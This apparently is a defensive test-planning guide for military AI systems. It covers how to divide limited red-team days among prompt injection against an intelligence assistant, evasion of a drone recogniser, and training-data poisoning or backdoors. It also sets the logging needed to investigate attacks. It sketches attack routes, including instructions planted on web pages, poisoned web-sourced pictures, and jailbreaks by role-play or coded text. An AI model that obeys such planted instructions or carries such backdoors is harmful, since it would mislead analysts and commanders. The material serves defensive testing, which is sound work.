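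A developer's assurance that outsiders can't access the training data is not enough reason to drop poisoning from the threat plan. In the survey of 271 practitioners by Grosse and colleagues, 71.6% said that their training data was closed to outsiders, but at least 42% of those took some of it from public sources. Of all respondents, 48.1% fine-tuned models from third parties.

Keeping a model secret is also a weaker defence against evasion than it seems. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the research organisation RAND (2022) attacked a small image classifier that labelled 73% of its pictures correctly. An attacker with full knowledge of the model cut this to 8%. An attacker who knew neither its design nor its training data still cut it to 18% by practising on a substitute model they had built. The researchers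 caution that results will differ for other models.

Physical conditions can remove an attack from the list. The same team designed patches to hide a Jeep from three detectors, using full knowledge of how the detectors worked. The patches cut detection to nearly zero when the team added them to pictures digitally. When the team printed them and filmed them from a drone, they stopped working above about 100 feet because the camera could no longer make out the pattern. Zhang and colleagues estimate that at realistic distances a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field. The planner in the example can therefore take patches on moving launchers off the list. Nets and plywood decoys stay on it, because they don't depend on fine patterns and the RAND team didn't test them.

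Some attacks also belong elsewhere in the test program because of the access they require. Zhang and colleagues left out attackers who alter pictures inside American networks, partly because anyone with that access could launch more destructive attacks. Most such cases belong in the cyber part of the plan. The exception is an intruder who wants to stay hidden, who may gain more from altering a few pictures than from crashing the network.

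### Grade the evidence and state the likelihood

Each attack on the list needs a grade for the best evidence that it works on a system like this one. Four grades are enough: an incident, an exercise on a realistic system, a laboratory result on a research model, or no evidence. The grade should be for the specific version of the attack on the list. Criminals have fooled face checks, but that does not count as an incident for a recogniser that uses aerial images taken from 10,000 feet. The likelihood of the attack needs a separate judgement.

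US intelligence analysts have rules for writing such judgements. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called ICD 203, comes from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. It doesn't bind test teams, but the official threat assessments they receive follow it. It requires analysts who express a likelihood to use one of two sets of seven terms, of which this is the first:

| Term | Probability |
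| --- | --- |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

These terms mean little unless the planner specifies the event and the period. If a fleet has a 4% chance of a poisoning attack in any one year, an attack has almost no chance of happening next year but is likely (56%) over 20 years of service. The planner can use a format that Mengesha and colleagues propose for counting incidents, which specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, the event to count, and the period. For example, the planner could ask how many of the 300 drones that fly near the front will miss a launcher in the next year because of a net or a decoy.

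Confidence is a separate judgement about the evidence behind the likelihood. A planner can be highly confident that an attack is unlikely, or have little confidence that it is likely. ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, and NIU, the National Intelligence University, reports that senior readers had been confused by assessments that did so. For the assistant, the plan might read:

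"The adversary will likely plant instructions for the assistant on web pages within ten years. We have moderate confidence in this judgement, because red teams have done this to similar assistants but we know of no army that has."

The likelihood of poisoning is harder to state. Suppose the planner thinks the chance over ten years could be anywhere from 1% to 60%. That range covers five of the seven terms, so writing "unlikely" because it sits near the middle would hide most of the uncertainty. It is better to give the range, then say in a separate sentence that confidence is low because nobody has searched the training pictures for tampering. Mengesha and colleagues set the confidence of an estimate by its most uncertain part, and that rule works well here too. Knowing exactly how many drones are in service does not help much if nobody knows how often poisoning goes unnoticed.

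Under ICD 203, analysts should also state the assumptions behind a judgement and the indicators that would change it. In the example, the planner assumes that the adversary doesn't know which websites supplied the training pictures. One indicator would be a break-in at the company that labels the pictures.

An intelligence practitioner complains in The Cipher Brief that the probability bands require analysts to make overly fine distinctions, and that very few of the thousands of assessments the writer has handled used them. The first complaint seems overstated, since two of the bands are 25 percentage points wide. But few planners could tell a 40% chance of poisoning from a 60% one, and a plan with three broad bands would lose little. Rating likelihood separately from confidence is the part most worth keeping.

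### Give every severe attack a minimum test

Any feasible attack that would defeat the mission should get a minimum amount of testing, however unlikely it seems. The planner should set this minimum before scoring any attacks, because it protects the program if the likelihood estimates are wrong. It should be the smallest test that could change someone's decision. In the example, the minimum is five days for each of the three kinds of attack.

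- For prompt injection, testers plant instructions in 300 documents of the kind the assistant reads. If it obeys none of them, it probably obeys that kind of instruction less than 1% of the time.
- For evasion, they fly the recogniser at mission height over a launcher that is first bare, then under a net, then next to a decoy. Without the bare launcher, they couldn't tell a successful net from a poor recogniser.
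- For poisoning, they trace where the pictures and the base model came from, scan the model, and see whether the acceptance testers notice copies with planted backdoors.

### Divide the remaining days

The three kinds of attack share 40 days of testing, and the minimum tests use 15 of them. The earlier example had 30 recorded prompt injections, 10 evasions and 3 poisonings. Dividing the 40 days in proportion to those counts would give 28, 9 and 3 days, but the minimum tests for poisoning take more than 3 days. Correcting the counts for unrecorded attacks gives 100, 100 and 300, which changes the division to 8, 8 and 24 days.

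The system and the adversary are the same in both plans, and the 21 extra days for poisoning come from the guess that 1% of poisonings reach the record. If the true figure is 3%, the corrected counts are equal and each attack gets about 13 days. If it is 0.3%, poisoning gets 33 days. Both methods also give three times as many days to an attack that is three times as common, although testers may learn most of what they can about it in the first week.

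A better division uses the consequence of a successful attack, the chance that this attacker can get the access it needs, and what a test day can reveal. The last of these is the chance that one day's testing finds a serious weakness, if there is one and earlier days have missed it. If that chance is r, then:

worth of d days = consequence × access × (1 − (1 − r)^d)

worth of the next day = consequence × access × r × (1 − r)^d

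The planner assigns each day of testing to the attack where one more day is worth the most, until no days are left. The inputs below are invented, and consequence is scored from 1 to 10.

| | Consequence | Access | Chance that a day finds the weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | 3: the analyst gets a misleading report but still has the pictures | 90%: anyone can publish a web page | 20%: scripts can try many variants overnight |
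| Evasion | 6: some launchers survive | 70%: the enemy must find a net or decoy that works | 10%: each variant needs a flight |
| Poisoning | 10: the whole fleet fails on a chosen day | 30%: some of the pictures came from the web | 5%: scans miss many backdoors |

The worth of the next day falls quickly for prompt injection and slowly for poisoning:

| Days already spent | Prompt injection | Evasion | Poisoning |
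| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 15 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

The first day is best spent on prompt injection, but after ten days on it, almost any other use of the time is better. Applying the rule to all 40 days gives 9 days for prompt injection, 17 for evasion and 14 for poisoning. The next table compares the three divisions and shows in brackets the chance of finding a serious weakness if there is one.

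| Method | Prompt injection | Evasion | Poisoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded counts | 28 days (over 99%) | 9 days (61%) | 3 days (14%) |
| Corrected counts | 8 days (83%) | 8 days (57%) | 24 days (71%) |
| Consequence, access and worth of a day | 9 days (87%) | 17 days (83%) | 14 days (51%) |

A planner who follows the recorded counts spends 19 more days on prompt injection than one who uses the last method, but those days raise the chance of finding the weakness there only from 87% to nearly 100%.

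The new inputs are also guesses, so the planner should change them one at a time and see what happens.

| Change | Prompt injection | Evasion | Poisoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9 | 17 | 14 |
| Poisoning: access is 10%, not 30% | 12 | 23 | 5 |
| Poisoning: access is 90%, not 30% | 6 | 11 | 23 |
| Poisoning: a day has a 10% chance, not 5% | 9 | 17 | 14 |
| Poisoning: a day has a 1% chance, not 5% | 12 | 23 | 5 |
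| Evasion: consequence is 3, not 6 | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Prompt injection: consequence is 6, not 3 | 12 | 16 | 12 |

The time given to poisoning ranges from 5 to 23 days, almost as widely as when the planner corrected the counts, so this method is not much steadier. Its advantage is that the program can check the inputs. Nobody can find out what share of the world's poisonings reaches the public record, but a few meetings with the developer could show whether access is closer to 10% or 90%. In this example, the planner should hold those meetings before dividing the days.

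In every row, prompt injection gets between 6 and 12 days, far fewer than the 28 it gets from the recorded counts. Evasion gets at least 11 days in every row, more than it gets from either set of counts.

The row where a day of testing for poisoning has a 1% chance of finding a backdoor shows why the minimum matters. The rule alone would give poisoning one day, because testing for it would be nearly useless. The minimum keeps it at five days, which is enough to trace the data and check whether the testers really are that bad at detecting backdoors.

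The formula makes two simplifications that planners may need to correct. It treats all days as equally expensive, but a day of flying costs more than a day at a desk. If costs differ a lot, planners can divide the worth of each day by its cost. The formula also assumes that each day has a fresh chance of success, but a second run of the same scanner will find nothing new. Spending 14 days on poisoning is therefore justified only if the testers have enough different methods to fill them.

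The testers should run the minimum tests first, then use what they learned to divide the remaining time again. The Department of War's manual calls for a "test-fix-test approach". If the assistant obeys a planted instruction on the first morning, some of the eight days still set aside for finding that weakness should go to testing the repair instead.

### Does planning without frequencies justify any fear?

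A program manager could fairly object that this procedure can justify testing for any threat. Nobody is known to have poisoned a military recogniser, yet the plan gives poisoning 14 of 40 days. If planners don't need evidence that adversaries use an attack, every office can ask for time to test its favourite threat, leaving less time for common attacks. Some research supports this objection. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that ordinary cyberattacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than the mathematical attacks in academic papers, if the attacker has access to the network. Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects from AI pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies, and that cheaper methods without any AI often work better.

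But both works reach these conclusions by examining access, cost and physical limits, without counting incidents. A planner can use the same tests to shorten the list. Patches on moving launchers fail because of their size. An attack that alters pictures inside the network is mostly a job for the cyber testers. The provably undetectable backdoor, which only a dishonest trainer can plant, fails because testers cannot find it. The program should schedule no inspection days for it and focus on controlling how the contractor trains the model. A feared attack passes all three tests if the adversary can afford it and has the access to carry it out, and if testers can investigate it.

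The example also shows the consequences of a mistake. If the planner gives poisoning 14 days and no adversary attempts it, nine of those days could have gone to other attacks, raising the chance of finding an evasion weakness from 83% to 91% and a prompt injection weakness from 87% to 93%. If the planner gives poisoning only the five-day minimum and an adversary has planted a backdoor, the chance of finding it is 23% instead of 51%. The second loss is larger, and it concerns the most damaging attack on the list. Different inputs could reverse this comparison, but a manager who wants to cut the days for poisoning can say which input they think is wrong.

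The objection is strongest against the scores. Anyone can write 10 for consequence and 90% for access. Access also shows only that an adversary could carry out an attack, not that it wants to. It helps if operators score consequence, while engineers and intelligence staff score access without seeing the operators' numbers. Each access score should also come with a short account of who would do what, where, and at roughly what cost. For poisoning, the account might describe an officer who posts 500 captioned pictures on a website that the developer is known to copy. If nobody can write such an account, the attack should get no testing time.

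### When recorded frequencies should lead

Frequencies are the better guide when attacks are common, the owner's monitoring catches most of them, and it catches the different kinds about equally well. Suppose a help-desk assistant on a military base logs every conversation. Its owner has recorded 1,000 attempts to make it break its rules: 700 by role-play, 200 in coded text and 100 in attached files. Unannounced tests show the owner catches 90% of the role-play attempts, 80% of the coded ones and 70% of those in files. Dividing each count by its catch rate gives corrected counts of about 778, 250 and 143. If the team has ten days for testing these three kinds, both the raw and the corrected counts give 7 days to role-play, 2 to coded text and 1 to files, rounded to whole days.

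The correction barely matters here because the three detection rates are close together and the owner has measured them. In the 40-day example, the inclusion probabilities were guesses that differed by a factor of 30. Spam, phishing and payment fraud often resemble the help-desk case more closely, because victims complain and defenders see many attempts. A planner can also mix the methods, for instance by using the help-desk log to divide the nine days for prompt injection among its variants. But the log covers only attempts that users typed in or attached, not instructions planted on web pages, so the planner should choose tests for those based on what access the attacker has.

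### What a reviewer should look for

Most mistakes in using the public record leave signs in a plan's wording or arithmetic. Each sign below comes with a question for the planner.

| In the plan | Question to ask |
| --- | --- |
| "No known incidents", used to mean "low likelihood" | If ten of these attacks had happened, how many would anyone have noticed? |
| "Skilled adversaries leave no trace", used to mean "high likelihood" | What access would the attack need, and what would a test find? |
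| A likelihood with no period or number of systems | Is that per year or over the whole service life, and for one drone or the fleet? |
| "Low confidence" in place of "low likelihood" | Is the event improbable, or is the evidence thin? |
| Days in the same proportions as the entries in a catalogue | How many of the entries are exercises, and whose systems did they attack? |
| "Evasion" or "poisoning" with no attacker | What does this attacker know, and what can this attacker touch? |
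| The highest score for consequence on every attack | Which of these failures would the commander accept first? |
| Most of the time on attacks with ready-made scripts | Would the division be the same if nobody had written the scripts? |

The first sign matters most because the phrase is often true and sounds like evidence. Unless the planner can show that the owner would have noticed most attacks of that kind, the plan should give a range instead and keep the minimum test.

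Cunningham and Dotter write that MITRE plans to release its code for imitating attacks and add it to Caldera, its tool for automated adversary exercises. The first of these ready-made scripts cover prompt injection, so testers may be tempted to fill the schedule with tests that are easy to run. The scripts should shorten the time that prompt injection needs, not increase its share of the testing time.

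Reviewers should also compare the list of attacks with the list of known weaknesses. The Department of War's manual forbids test teams from leaving out a component because they know it will fail. A plan that omits evasion because "the recogniser is known to struggle with nets" breaks that rule and hides the weakness from the commander who will rely on the system.

### Require logs that would show the next attack

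A threat plan can improve the evidence for later plans by requiring the system to keep records that investigators would need. Under the Department of War's manual, testing should produce data on whether a system can detect anomalies from cyber events, determine their cause, and report enough facts for someone to fix them. Planners can cite this to justify requiring logs in the contract.

Zhang and colleagues show the value of noticing an attack early. When they added simulated metal reflectors to radar images of vehicles, a detector's score for finding and identifying the vehicles fell from 57% to 32%. Retraining the detector on such images raised the score to 56%. They estimate that a defender needs days to weeks to develop a countermeasure and only hours to send out a software update, but that the time needed to notice the attack is "highly variable" and depends on luck, spot checks or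 statistical alerts. They recommend support teams that can quickly detect and respond to threats to AI systems. Such teams will need evidence to examine.

For the system in the example, the contract should require these records:

- every picture the recogniser processed, with its answer, its confidence score, the time, the place and the version of the model
- every web page the assistant read, as the assistant received it, since the attacker can change the page later, and every action it took
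- the training pictures themselves, with the source, date and labeller of each one, and a copy of every model version and base model
- every query from outside the program, with the account that sent it
- every error that a reviewer finds, with "cause unknown" as a permitted answer, so that analysts don't file possible attacks under "fog"

How long a program keeps its records matters as much as what they contain. If attacks on AI came to light as slowly as the zero-days in Symantec's records, which took 312 days on average, 90 days of logs would cover only about 25% of attacks by the time they were discovered. A year of logs would cover 69%, and three years 97%. Video takes up the most storage. Ten hours at five megabits a second is about 22 gigabytes, so 300 drones that each fly 100 such missions a year would produce about 675 terabytes. A program that can't keep all of it should keep every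 frame in which the recogniser reported something, plus a random sample of the rest, since any launchers it missed would be in those other frames.

An enemy can also capture the logs on a drone, and a log stored only on the aircraft is lost with it. The contract should therefore require that logs be encrypted and transferred after each flight. It should also give the government the right to read the logs without the contractor's help, because a contractor may not want to find an attack on its own product.

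Developers can build some of this in early. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists "cognitive instrumentation" among its test methods, which means recording what the software perceived and decided as well as what the vehicle did. It also lists continuous testing, which needs the same records. If developers leave the test instruments in the delivered system, investigators can use them to examine a strange failure in service.

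The program should also test the logs before the system enters service. A red team can carry out one evasion, one prompt injection and one poisoning attack, wait a month, then give investigators the logs and a vague complaint, such as "the reports from the northern sector seem thin". If the investigators can't find all three attacks, they can tell the developer what the logs failed to record while there is still time to add it.
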